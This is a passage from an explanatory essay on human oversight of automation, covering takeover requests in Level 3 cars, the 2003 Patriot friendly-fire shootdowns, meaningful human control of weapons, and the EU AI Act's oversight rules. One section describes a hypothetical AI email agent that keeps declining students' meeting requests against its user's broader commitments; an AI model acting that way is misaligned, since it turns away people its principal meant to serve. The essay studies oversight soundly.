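Uber's operator was supposed to watch the road all the time, and so are the drivers of many ordinary cars. The engineering body SAE International grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver monitors it constantly. At Level 3, or "conditional automation", the car does all the driving under certain conditions. As *When Context Dominates* (2026) explains, the driver can do something else but must be ready to intervene when the car issues a takeover request. At Level 4, the car must reach a safe state without anyone's help.

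Level 3 drivers therefore don't have to keep watching a machine that rarely fails, which is the requirement people find hardest. But they are much more distracted when they have to take over.

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) contains the main international rules for such cars. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on roads without pedestrians or cyclists and with a barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original version, in force since January 2021, limited these systems to 60 km/h. An amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h from January 2023. The United Nations lists 57 parties to the regulation. The British Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* describes such a system as "in primary control of the vehicle".

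If such a car approaches roadworks that were not on its map, it must issue a takeover request (a "transition demand" in the regulation) as soon as it detects them. The request must include a visual signal and either a sound or a vibration. Any film the driver is watching on the car's screen must stop. The car keeps driving in the meantime. Within four seconds, the warning must become more insistent and include a vibration or a similar physical signal.

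If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car starts what the regulation calls a "minimum risk manoeuvre". It must wait at least ten seconds after the request began, unless the car or the system has a severe failure. The car switches on its hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared, which is firm but well short of an emergency stop. It stops on the hard shoulder or in another safe area if it can change lanes, and otherwise in its own lane. It must not move off again until someone operates it by hand.

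When an event is known in advance, such as the motorway exit where the system has to stop driving, the system must prompt the driver early enough that the car can stop completely before that point if the driver doesn't respond. Flight 447 had no such fallback if the crew failed to respond, because an airliner cannot stop in flight.

The regulation also reverses several of Uber's choices. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake by itself, at full force if necessary, and it may wait until the danger has passed before handing control to the driver. Switching off the lane-keeping system must not switch off the ordinary emergency brakes.

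The car must also check that a driver is available to take over. It issues a takeover request if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unfastens the belt. It must also have detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the past 30 seconds. If it hasn't, it gives a warning, and after 15 seconds of warning it asks the driver to take over. These checks can detect that a driver has fallen asleep, but not whether a driver who is awake knows what the traffic is doing.

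### How long drivers take

Researchers usually measure takeover time from the start of the request to the driver's first manual input. It is much easier to measure than how well the person then drives, which *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) treats separately as takeover quality.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, tested 26 people in a driving simulator at 70 mph. The car asked them to resume control when there was no emergency, in some trials while they were watching it drive and in others while they were reading. Takeover times ranged from about 2 to about 26 seconds. The median was about 4.5 seconds after watching and 6 after reading, so the differences between individuals were far larger than the average effect of reading.

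A driver who takes 26 seconds would miss the ten-second limit, and a car approved to the UN rules could already have stopped by then. But these drivers had no reason to hurry, and some may have been able to respond in three seconds but chose to put the magazine away first.

In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies and found that drivers took over more quickly, on average, in more urgent situations. Drivers were also quicker when they were not holding a device or doing a visual task, when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment, and when the request included a sound or vibration. Age had no consistent effect. The researchers suggest that future work should separate drivers' ability to take over from their motivation to do so.

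Some of these findings support the UN rules, which require more than a dashboard light. Others expose a gap in the rules. The car must stop a film on its own screen but cannot stop one on the driver's phone, and handheld devices are among the things that slow drivers' responses.

A volunteer who has had one takeover request in the past hour responds faster to the next. A car owner may go months without one, so experiments that repeat the request many times probably make drivers look quicker than they will be on the road.

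Average takeover times can also hide the slowest drivers. Zhang and colleagues found that when the average takeover time was longer, individual times were also more spread out. In a later talk, *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) pointed out that their analysis used averages, that some drivers could have taken much longer, and that collisions come from those outliers. In a made-up example, if drivers need three seconds on average but one in a thousand needs more than ten, then with a million takeovers a year, a thousand cars would begin braking to a standstill in traffic because nobody had responded.

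Researchers have since looked for ways to fit the time allowed for taking over to the driver. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, covers how long drivers take to take over, how long they are given and how well they perform. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) proposes adjusting the time allowed to the circumstances. Its simulator experiment combined three levels of traffic with three versions of a memory task, in which people compared each new item with one they had seen or heard a few steps earlier. The request to take over came seven seconds before the car would have reached a collision blocking the road.

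*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) describes a simulator experiment at Delft University of Technology that used the same seven-second warning and nine combinations of traffic and side task. The experiment tracked drivers' eyes and examined how awareness of the situation and spare mental capacity affected their reaction times and driving quality. Measuring both is better than timing only the first movement, because it can reveal a driver who reacts quickly but drives badly.

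In both experiments, the request came only 30 to 60 seconds after automated driving began. That is long enough for a driver to become distracted, but not to become as drowsy or deeply absorbed as after an hour on a motorway. The drivers had also been told about the system's limits that same day, at least in the adaptive-timing experiment, and they knew they were there to take over. Studies of ordinary journeys, such as *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), avoid these artificial conditions, but researchers cannot make a hazard appear on a real road whenever they need one.

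### Touching the wheel and understanding the road

According to *When Context Dominates*, a successful takeover includes regaining awareness of the situation, interpreting the system's request and physically returning to the controls. The physical part can come first. A driver who hears an alarm may grab the wheel within two seconds, before noticing a lorry braking ahead or a car approaching fast in the next lane. Another driver may spend six seconds looking at the road and mirrors before touching anything. The second driver would score worse on takeover time but may well be safer.

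Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to Manual*, measured how drivers behaved after resuming control in a simulator. Depending on the condition, the automation switched off either at regular intervals or when the driver had been looking away from the road for a certain time. Drivers who could predict the change looked at the road more steadily, and after about ten seconds they also steered more steadily. In both conditions, however, drivers took around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise the car's position in its lane.

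This shows that someone can be in charge of a car well before they are driving it normally. The drivers were not necessarily about to crash during those 40 seconds. A car can wander slightly within its lane without hitting anything, and a simulator gives drivers less of a feel for the car's movement. But a small weakness in steering may matter much more if the road bends sharply or another vehicle cuts in during that time.

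UN Regulation No. 157 makes some allowance for the difference. If a driver responds to a request only by taking hold of the wheel, the system must confirm that the driver is attentive before handing over. Drivers count as attentive if they look mainly at the road ahead or the mirrors, or if their head movements are directed mainly towards the driving task. The car may also keep correcting the steering after the handover and withdraw this help gradually, which could be useful during the unsteady period that Merat and colleagues found.

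Gaze is only an indirect measure of understanding. Drivers can look straight at the road and not take in what is on it, especially if they are still thinking about an email. A camera cannot easily detect whether they know why they have been asked to take over.

Drivers also get less from the ten seconds than it may seem. The car must wait at least that long before it starts to stop, but the transition ends as soon as an attentive driver takes control. A driver could spend most of that time studying the traffic while the car continues to drive, but a growing alarm and a vibrating seat are more likely to encourage the driver to grab the wheel immediately. A car could instead display the reason for the request and the position of nearby traffic, giving the driver something useful to look at.

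### Ten seconds at 130 km/h

At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows for these systems, a car travels 36.1 metres every second. The distances in this table are that speed multiplied by the times discussed above.

| Time | Distance | What might happen in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 72 metres | A quick driver touches the wheel |
| 10 seconds | 361 metres | The car waits before starting to stop by itself |
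| 40 seconds | 1,444 metres | A driver's steering becomes steady again |

If nobody responds, the car needs more road to stop. The stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration. At 36.1 metres per second, with a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, this is 36.1² ÷ 8, or about 163 metres, and braking takes nine seconds. If the car maintains its speed for the full ten seconds before braking, it travels about 524 metres between the request and the stop. It therefore has to make the request at least half a kilometre before a known exit, which is easy for a car with a map.

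A car can react to an unexpected obstacle only once its sensors detect it. The radar on Uber's 2018 test car reached up to 180 metres, which a car at 130 km/h covers in five seconds. Newer sensors may reach further, but to give a driver 40 seconds they would need to detect the obstacle almost 1.5 km away, beyond bends, hills and other traffic. For sudden hazards, no improvement in the takeover request will give people the time they need. The car has to be able to brake or avoid the obstacle itself, and to drive safely for as long as the handover takes.

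A car that can do all of this almost doesn't need a driver. It may still need one at roadworks or in bad weather, where it can slow down or stop but cannot work out how to proceed.

### Stopping and asking a remote worker

Elish recounts that Google's self-driving project concluded it could not reasonably solve what engineers call the "handoff problem". The project stopped trying to build a car that did most of the driving but relied on the person inside to take over at the hardest moments. It later became Waymo, which runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat.

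When a driverless taxi meets something it can't interpret, it can slow down or stop and send a question to a remote worker. The worker looks at the car's camera images and might confirm that a lane is closed or suggest a way around a parked lorry. This is called remote assistance, and the car still steers and brakes itself. Remote driving, in which a person operates the controls from a distance, would bring back the problem of sudden takeovers and add the delay of a wireless connection.

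At first, the remote worker knows even less about the situation than a driver who has been watching a film, because the worker has not seen the road leading up to it and cannot feel the car move. The arrangement can still work because a stationary car usually gives the worker time to look around. Taking 40 seconds to do so delays the passengers, whereas the car in the Level 3 example covered 1.4 kilometres of motorway in that time.

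Stopping has its own risks. A stationary car in a fast lane can cause a crash, and one that stops at a junction can block an ambulance. Remote workers can also fall behind when many cars need help at once, for example if a power cut turns off every traffic light in a city. If a company has only enough staff for an ordinary day, stopped cars would then wait on the streets for help.

Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that the company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This is strong evidence that a car can drive much more safely than people do without a driver ready to take over. The figure covers all of the cars' driving, so it does not show how well they handle the rare situations that confuse them.

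Freeway construction has been one of those situations. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure. One tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

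A person in the driver's seat would probably have understood what a row of police cars meant. Remote assistance helps in such a scene only if the car detects that it needs advice or someone else notices the problem. Uber's software had the same weakness in Tempe, where it was wrong about Herzberg for more than four seconds before it detected an emergency. A car that mistakes a closed road for an open one will not request advice about it, so someone outside the car has to act first, for example by marking the closure on the fleet's shared map before the first car arrives.

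## Patriot missiles and the demand for meaningful human control of weapons

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and killed all three people on board. As in Tempe, software had misclassified an object. But unlike Uber's operator, the crew that shot down the Tornado was watching its screen, and it still fired. Ten years later, campaigners began to demand "meaningful human control" of weapons, and the Patriot incidents help explain why they included the word "meaningful".

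Patriot consists of a radar, missile launchers and a control station, and the US Army uses it against both aircraft and missiles. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes its two modes: semi-automatic, in which the system fires only if an operator authorises it, and automatic, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s.

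Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft also fly and mistakes are much more likely. Early studies, including Hawley's, found the mode's rules too "brittle" to handle unusual or ambiguous cases reliably. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode, but changed its mind after the 1991 Gulf War, when crews had to defend against Iraqi ballistic missiles that arrived too fast for people to direct every step.

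### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, the Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on its radar display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was heading straight for the battery. The crew fired in self-defence. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the shootdown.

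Patriot classified objects partly by their flight profile. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types in use around the world instead of the ones Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's descent met these criteria. Patriot also used "identification friend or foe" (IFF), in which the battery sends a radio signal and a friendly aircraft replies automatically. The Tornado didn't reply.

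The crew had about a minute to decide. According to slides from a course on MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), a Patriot crew could normally query the aircraft, look up its flight path history, or consult other sources such as a radar aircraft. The slides allow 10 to 60 seconds for verifying and identifying a target, which could use up all the time this crew had.

Several of these checks were also unavailable or misleading. The battery's encrypted IFF was working, but the Tornado's had a fault, probably in its power supply, that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew reached its headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and did not have the wider picture of air traffic. As with the stall warning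 on Flight 447, silence was ambiguous, since it could mean either that the object was hostile or that its transponder was broken.

Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because its flight path was about to change and Patriot would then have reclassified it. But the Patriot crew had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Waiting could also have killed the Patriot crew if the symbol had been right.

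The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the Patriot crew's training, the missing communications and the route that airspace planners had given the Tornado. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports the American finding that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and had not been negligent.

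### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a "second look" before any launch. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so no missile could be launched until someone returned a launcher to ready. The second shootdown, on 2 April, happened under this arrangement.

In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted to prepare for an engagement, but either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired by itself. The interceptor's seeker searched for the nonexistent missile and found the F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White.

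US Central Command gave a different account, reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Central Command found that one battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and notified the command centre, which made the same mistake, and then a second battery did too. Each report made the other units more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

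The two accounts differ on whether anyone meant to fire, and the public evidence does not settle this. In both, the additional people made things worse. In Hawley's account, the safety step itself triggered the launch, while in Central Command's account, three groups of operators confirmed one another's error. A second person is a useful check only if they are likely to make different mistakes from the first.

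An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight bias, and Central Command said in 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### Training, trust and the rarity of enemies

The general in charge of the Army's air defence centre described the operators' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic," and asked Hawley's laboratory how they could be vigilant at the right moment.

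Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, traced the problem to decisions made years before the war. A series of tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but developers had not fully fixed this and crew training did not cover it. The Army often put inexperienced people in key positions and trained them mainly in fixed routines. Its own board of inquiry criticised these "rote drills" and called Patriot "too lethal" for crews with such limited training. Hawley saw automation bias in how crews followed the system's output, but he warned against blaming them, since the Army had taught them to trust the machine.

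Hawley had predicted such trouble in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he had some interest in being proved right. But the British inquiry also blamed the training, and so did the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense. The board reported that operators were trained to trust the software, which ran largely automatically under a procedure suited to heavy missile attacks.

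In the Iraq war, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down two of the aircraft, or about one per 20,000 sorties. But US batteries made only 11 engagements. Nine were against enemy missiles, and the other two, or 18 percent, were against their own side. Friendly aircraft so outnumbered enemy missiles that even a low error rate per sortie made a large share of engagements mistaken. Alarms for rare faults are untrustworthy for the same reason. A crew that looked only at how seldom Patriot made mistakes would have trusted it far too much when it recommended firing.

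The Defense Science Board still judged the missile defence a substantial success, because none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. It wanted more operator control over the system, better identification equipment and safe corridors for returning aircraft.

The Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley reported in 2017 that training was still too short, and that similar errors recurred in tests whenever operators faced a situation they had not practised. He concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated. American air defences already had to be under "positive human control", but nobody had clearly defined the term. In his experience, officials considered the requirement met if there was "a warm body" at the control station.

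### Control or judgment

*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36 on British weapons. By 2014 the phrase was central to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers.

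In these talks, an autonomous weapon is one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activates it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. Article 36 held that people, not computers, should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force and morally responsible for them.

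The US Department of Defense uses different wording in its directive on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, which says that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Supporters of the campaigners' wording have objected that "judgment" is more passive than "control". A commander can exercise judgment when sending a weapon into an area even if nobody can influence what it does there, whereas control suggests that someone can still affect the outcome.

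In the Tornado case, the Patriot crew made a judgment and controlled the launch. Whether the level of judgment was "appropriate" or the control was "meaningful" depends on how those words are defined, and states have never agreed on a definition of either.

### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to define the term. They argue that a person can be present, or even cause the outcome deliberately, without being in control. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on causes what follows, but has too little information to decide anything.

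Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this theory, people are responsible for an action if it comes from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is their own. A man with a severe fear of open spaces may see someone injured in the street and know that he ought to help, but be unable to leave the house. His decisions do not respond to a reason he accepts. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but those reasons belong to somebody else. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn these two requirements into conditions for a system made up of people and machines.

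The first condition, tracking, requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons, and to keep doing so if the reasons or facts were different. Suppose a commander does not want to attack a building if there are children inside. The system tracks this reason only if it would detect children when they were there, would not report them when they were absent, and would call off the attack because of them. Its behaviour would also have to change if the commander's reasons changed.

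Good results do not prove tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the classifier had learned to detect the snow, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects. This person need not be in control at the last moment. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to drive safely by the time of the crash, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving.

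The same person must have both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for using it properly. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon, so nobody meets the condition, even though everyone means well.

A system can meet both conditions and still do great harm. If a commander knows that a weapon cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers and uses it for that reason, the attack is under meaningful human control, even though the commander is guilty of a crime. The theory is a way to identify who controls a weapon, while judging how they use it is a matter for law and morality.

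### The theory applied to Patriot

The people who designed and operated Patriot wanted it to destroy missiles that threatened their troops and to spare friendly aircraft. The software responded to a flight profile and a missing radio reply. These usually accompanied a real threat, but when a friendly aircraft had the same features, Patriot labelled it a missile.

The crew could have made up for this if it had had independent evidence. But it relied on the symbol and the failed IFF query, so it would have fired at anything that produced them. Because the display did not reflect whether the aircraft was friendly, having a person press the button did not make the system more responsive to that fact, which was the most important reason not to fire.

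The F/A-18 case is an even clearer failure of tracking if Hawley's account is right. The tactical director had a reason to hold fire for the moment and gave an order he thought was consistent with that, but the order caused the launcher to fire.

Tracing fails here much as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagined. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado presumably knew that it would have to answer for firing, but its training had not covered the system's tendency to misclassify. The people who had seen the test results were not at the controls. Hawley understood the danger well but had no authority over how the Army used Patriot. A person can therefore press the button without satisfying either condition.

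Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven seem to intend something stricter than the literal meaning of "in a position to understand", because they say that tracing requires people who are able and motivated to prevent harm before it happens. Taken literally, the phrase would cover senior officials who could have read the test reports, and half of the tracing condition would be satisfied even though nobody used the knowledge.

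*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert et al., 2021) translates the theory into four properties that engineers can design for. The table compares these properties with Patriot in 2003, using Hawley's account of the F/A-18.

| Property | Patriot in 2003 |
|---|---|
| The system has an explicit set of morally significant situations in which it may operate, and stays within it | Batteries used broad, worldwide missile criteria in airspace full of friendly aircraft |
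| People and the machine have compatible representations of the situation | The tactical director meant "ready" as preparation, but in automatic mode it allowed the launcher to fire |
| A person's responsibility matches their ability and authority to control the system | A board wanted to reprimand the tactical director for not undoing a launch he had not intended |
| The machine's actions have explicit links to people who are aware of their moral responsibility | The crews who fired had not learned about the errors found in tests |

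These properties are easier to check than whether a weapon "responds to reasons". A reviewer can ask for the list of permitted situations, or compare what an operator thinks a command does with what it actually does. But someone still has to decide which situations are morally significant.

### Can anyone measure it?

The United States has criticised "meaningful human control" as subjective and ambiguous. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concede part of this criticism, saying that someone has to decide whose reasons count and how reliably a system must respond to them.

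Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, found a further ambiguity in the term "reason", which can mean either whatever motivates a commander or what actually counts for or against an attack. Veluwenkamp prefers the second meaning, but under it, tracking alone cannot show who is responsible. If the presence of children is a reason for everybody not to attack, a system that responds to it is not responding to anyone in particular.

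Parts of the theory can still be tested. An army could show crews a mix of recorded missile tracks and friendly aircraft with silent transponders, then count how often they fire at each. If they fire at exactly the objects the software labels as missiles, their approval adds nothing. The army could also ask operators which objects the system tends to confuse. Such tests would distinguish trained supervisors from operators who just approve the software's labels, which the requirement for "positive human control" failed to do. They would not determine how many errors are acceptable.

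### Control before the launch

A second group of critics thinks the debate pays too much attention to the final decision to fire. *AI and Autonomy in War*, a report by the American military research organisation CNA, argues that common fears about autonomous weapons overlook how armed forces use them, as part of a larger process for applying force. The legal scholar Mark Roorda similarly argues that commanders keep enough control if they follow NATO's procedures for choosing targets and weapons. Others, including the philosopher Peter Asaro, insist instead that a person must decide on each attack close to the time it happens.

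Much of the evidence about Patriot supports the critics. The British inquiry found that most of the causes were choices made before the Tornado took off. Narrower criteria for identifying Iraqi missiles, written before the war, or a return route that avoided the batteries might have protected the aircraft more reliably than a sharper operator with one minute to think. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that control can be distant in this way, and that changing the surroundings can help. For example, a car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under control if it has a separate lane.

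They disagree with Roorda about whether existing procedures are enough. A general who sends out an autonomous weapon would have to judge whether it can comply with the law in that place, how much supervision it needs, whether the staff could switch it off at once, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. An order to consider these questions does not give the general the knowledge to answer them. The Army had procedures in 2003, and its crews followed them. Moving control to an earlier stage works only if the people at that stage understand the weapon better than the crew does.

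### When approval makes things worse

Requiring a person's consent can also make a weapon too slow to use. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific permission. Ballistic missiles often leave too little time for such a request, so Hawley considered Patriot effectively out of the war. No more missiles came after the order.

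Hawley supports a high degree of automation against a saturation attack, in which many missiles arrive at once. Operators who distrust the system and examine each target would be overwhelmed, and some of the missiles would get through. In Iraq, where there were thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile, closer examination made more sense.

So the right amount of human involvement depends on the threat, which is a reasonable argument for the American word "appropriate". But a commander has to decide in advance when the situation calls for automatic fire, and a switch between two modes is a crude way to express that decision. Hawley's main complaint about the automatic mode was that it gave operators so few chances to influence what the system would engage.

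### Setting terms for AI agents

AI agents pose the same problem, though with less danger. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to them with the example of an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dealing with dozens of messages an hour. She would lose most of the benefit of delegating if she approved each reply, but she would learn too little about what the agent was doing if she looked only at weekly totals.

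The agent might decline one student's request for a meeting because its user's calendar is full, and another's because it came at short notice. Each refusal is reasonable, but over a week most of the people it turns away are students, and the user believes she has a duty to support them. The agent has tracked what Baum and colleagues call proximal reasons, which concern a single action, but missed a distal reason, a broader commitment that should shape its decisions as a whole.

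They propose exercising much of the control in advance through a "normative agenda". She writes down what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, which values it should weigh when the rules don't cover a case, and when it must hand a decision back to her. For example, she could tell it that students take priority over journalists, that it must never forward unpublished work, and that it should consult her before declining a third student in one week. Afterwards she inspects what it did and revises the agenda.

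The agenda has to affect what the agent does. Baum and colleagues want developers to train agents to respond to such terms, and to add limits that hold even if the training fails, such as blocking a tool or stopping the agent when it seems too uncertain. They also argue that the research leader remains answerable for the results even if she was not at fault, because she could have taken precautions. She owes the neglected students an explanation, though she does not necessarily deserve blame.

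This is a philosophical proposal, and Baum and colleagues do not test whether people can write good agendas or notice from the records where the agendas went wrong. Patriot's classification criteria were also instructions written in advance. Tests had exposed their weakness, but the people who could have revised the system and the training did too little. The research leader can apologise to a student and correct the agenda the same afternoon, but the first case nobody foresaw with a weapon may kill someone, so far more of the inspection has to happen before anyone uses it.

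### What states decided in 2026

At informal UN exchanges on military AI in Geneva in June 2026, Bode (2026), a professor at the University of Southern Denmark, warned of "nominal" human control, in which people seem to perform an important function but lack the time, information or mental capacity for it. Bode recommended that operators be able to compare a system's output with other sources, challenge it, and report problems to its designers. Patriot operators largely lacked a way to make such reports. Bode also pointed to measures for "human judgment and control" in a draft by the convention's expert group, which combines the American term, "judgment", with the campaigners' term, "control".

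The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026). The report contained elements for an international instrument but did not settle the instrument's legal form. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called on governments to use the report as the basis for a treaty to be negotiated within one year.

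The convention's review conference met from 16 November until the early hours of 21 November. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the conference gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a mandate to negotiate binding rules, which 163 states had called for in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

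The convention works by consensus, so a few governments can block what most want. More than 100 states favoured a treaty, but Russia obstructed stricter limits and the United States did not support binding rules, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), which cites The Guardian.

A treaty might still not cover a case like the Tornado, because the talks concern weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, and a human crew fired that missile. It might also not cover software that recommends targets and leaves the decision to an officer. Journalists have reported that Israel's army used two such systems, Lavender and The Gospel, to identify suspected targets in Gaza. Bode considers such software perhaps the best illustration of nominal control, because the officer has the final say but may have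 no independent way to check the recommendation.

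## The EU law that requires human oversight of AI

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. It does not cover military systems, but many of the civilian systems it covers resemble the software that recommends targets to officers, in that a computer makes a recommendation about a person and somebody else accepts or rejects it. High-risk uses include ranking job applicants, assessing whether someone can repay a loan, and recognising faces at a distance. The Act places duties on both the "provider", which develops the system, and the "deployer", which uses it professionally.

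### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the main rules. Its first paragraph requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Under the second, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from both normal use and foreseeable misuse.

The third paragraph requires oversight to match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context. The provider can build a measure into the system, such as a stop button, or specify one for the deployer to carry out, such as rechecking rejected applications.

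The fourth paragraph requires the system to enable overseers to understand its capacities and limitations, watch for malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, decide not to use the system in a particular case, and stop it safely. These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a system that ranks CVs may not need the same controls as a factory robot.

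The same paragraph requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output too readily. A warning on the screen might satisfy this, even if the overseer stops noticing it after a week. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe the division of responsibility for the problem as asymmetric. The provider must enable awareness, but the deployer decides how many cases an overseer has to review in an hour.

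The fifth paragraph adds a check for remote biometric identification. If a stadium's cameras match a visitor's face to a photograph of a banned person, the stadium may not act on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. Separate verification matters because people can otherwise confirm one another's mistakes, as the Patriot operators did in Iraq.

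This requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. The exception therefore covers some of the users whose mistakes can lead to someone being detained.

### What the deployer has to do

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of deployers, the companies that use high-risk systems. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the authorities and the provider or distributor.

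Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before using such a system in the workplace. Deployers must tell people when such a system makes or supports decisions about them in areas such as recruitment or credit. Neither article requires anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch.

### When the duties apply

These duties were originally due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them in an amending regulation signed on 8 July 2026. Many descriptions of the Act still give the original date. The wording of Articles 14 and 26 stayed the same.

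| Type of high-risk system | Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including recruitment, credit scoring and remote biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

According to the regulation, the delay is due to the late arrival of technical standards and of the national authorities that will enforce the rules. The regulation also allows the Commission to limit some requirements, including those in Article 14, for Annex I products whose safety laws already give equivalent protection.

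Systems on the market before these dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A private employer that buys a ranking tool in early 2027 could therefore keep using it without these duties as long as its design doesn't change significantly. The tool would come under the rules if a routine update to its underlying model counted as a significant change. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change.

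### A recruiter reviews a ranking

Suppose a company receives 300 applications for a job. Its software ranks them and shows a recruiter the top 20. The recruiter has taken an online course that included a slide on automation bias. Each score comes with a list of the factors behind it, and she can override any score or switch the ranking off. The company could claim to meet every item in Article 14's list.

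In practice, she has one afternoon for the shortlist, and her manager judges her by how quickly she fills vacancies. She can accept the ranking with one click but must write an explanation to override it. She never sees the other 280 applications, so she cannot notice a good candidate whom the software ranked 150th. A court might well decide that this is not effective oversight, but the Act does not define "effective".

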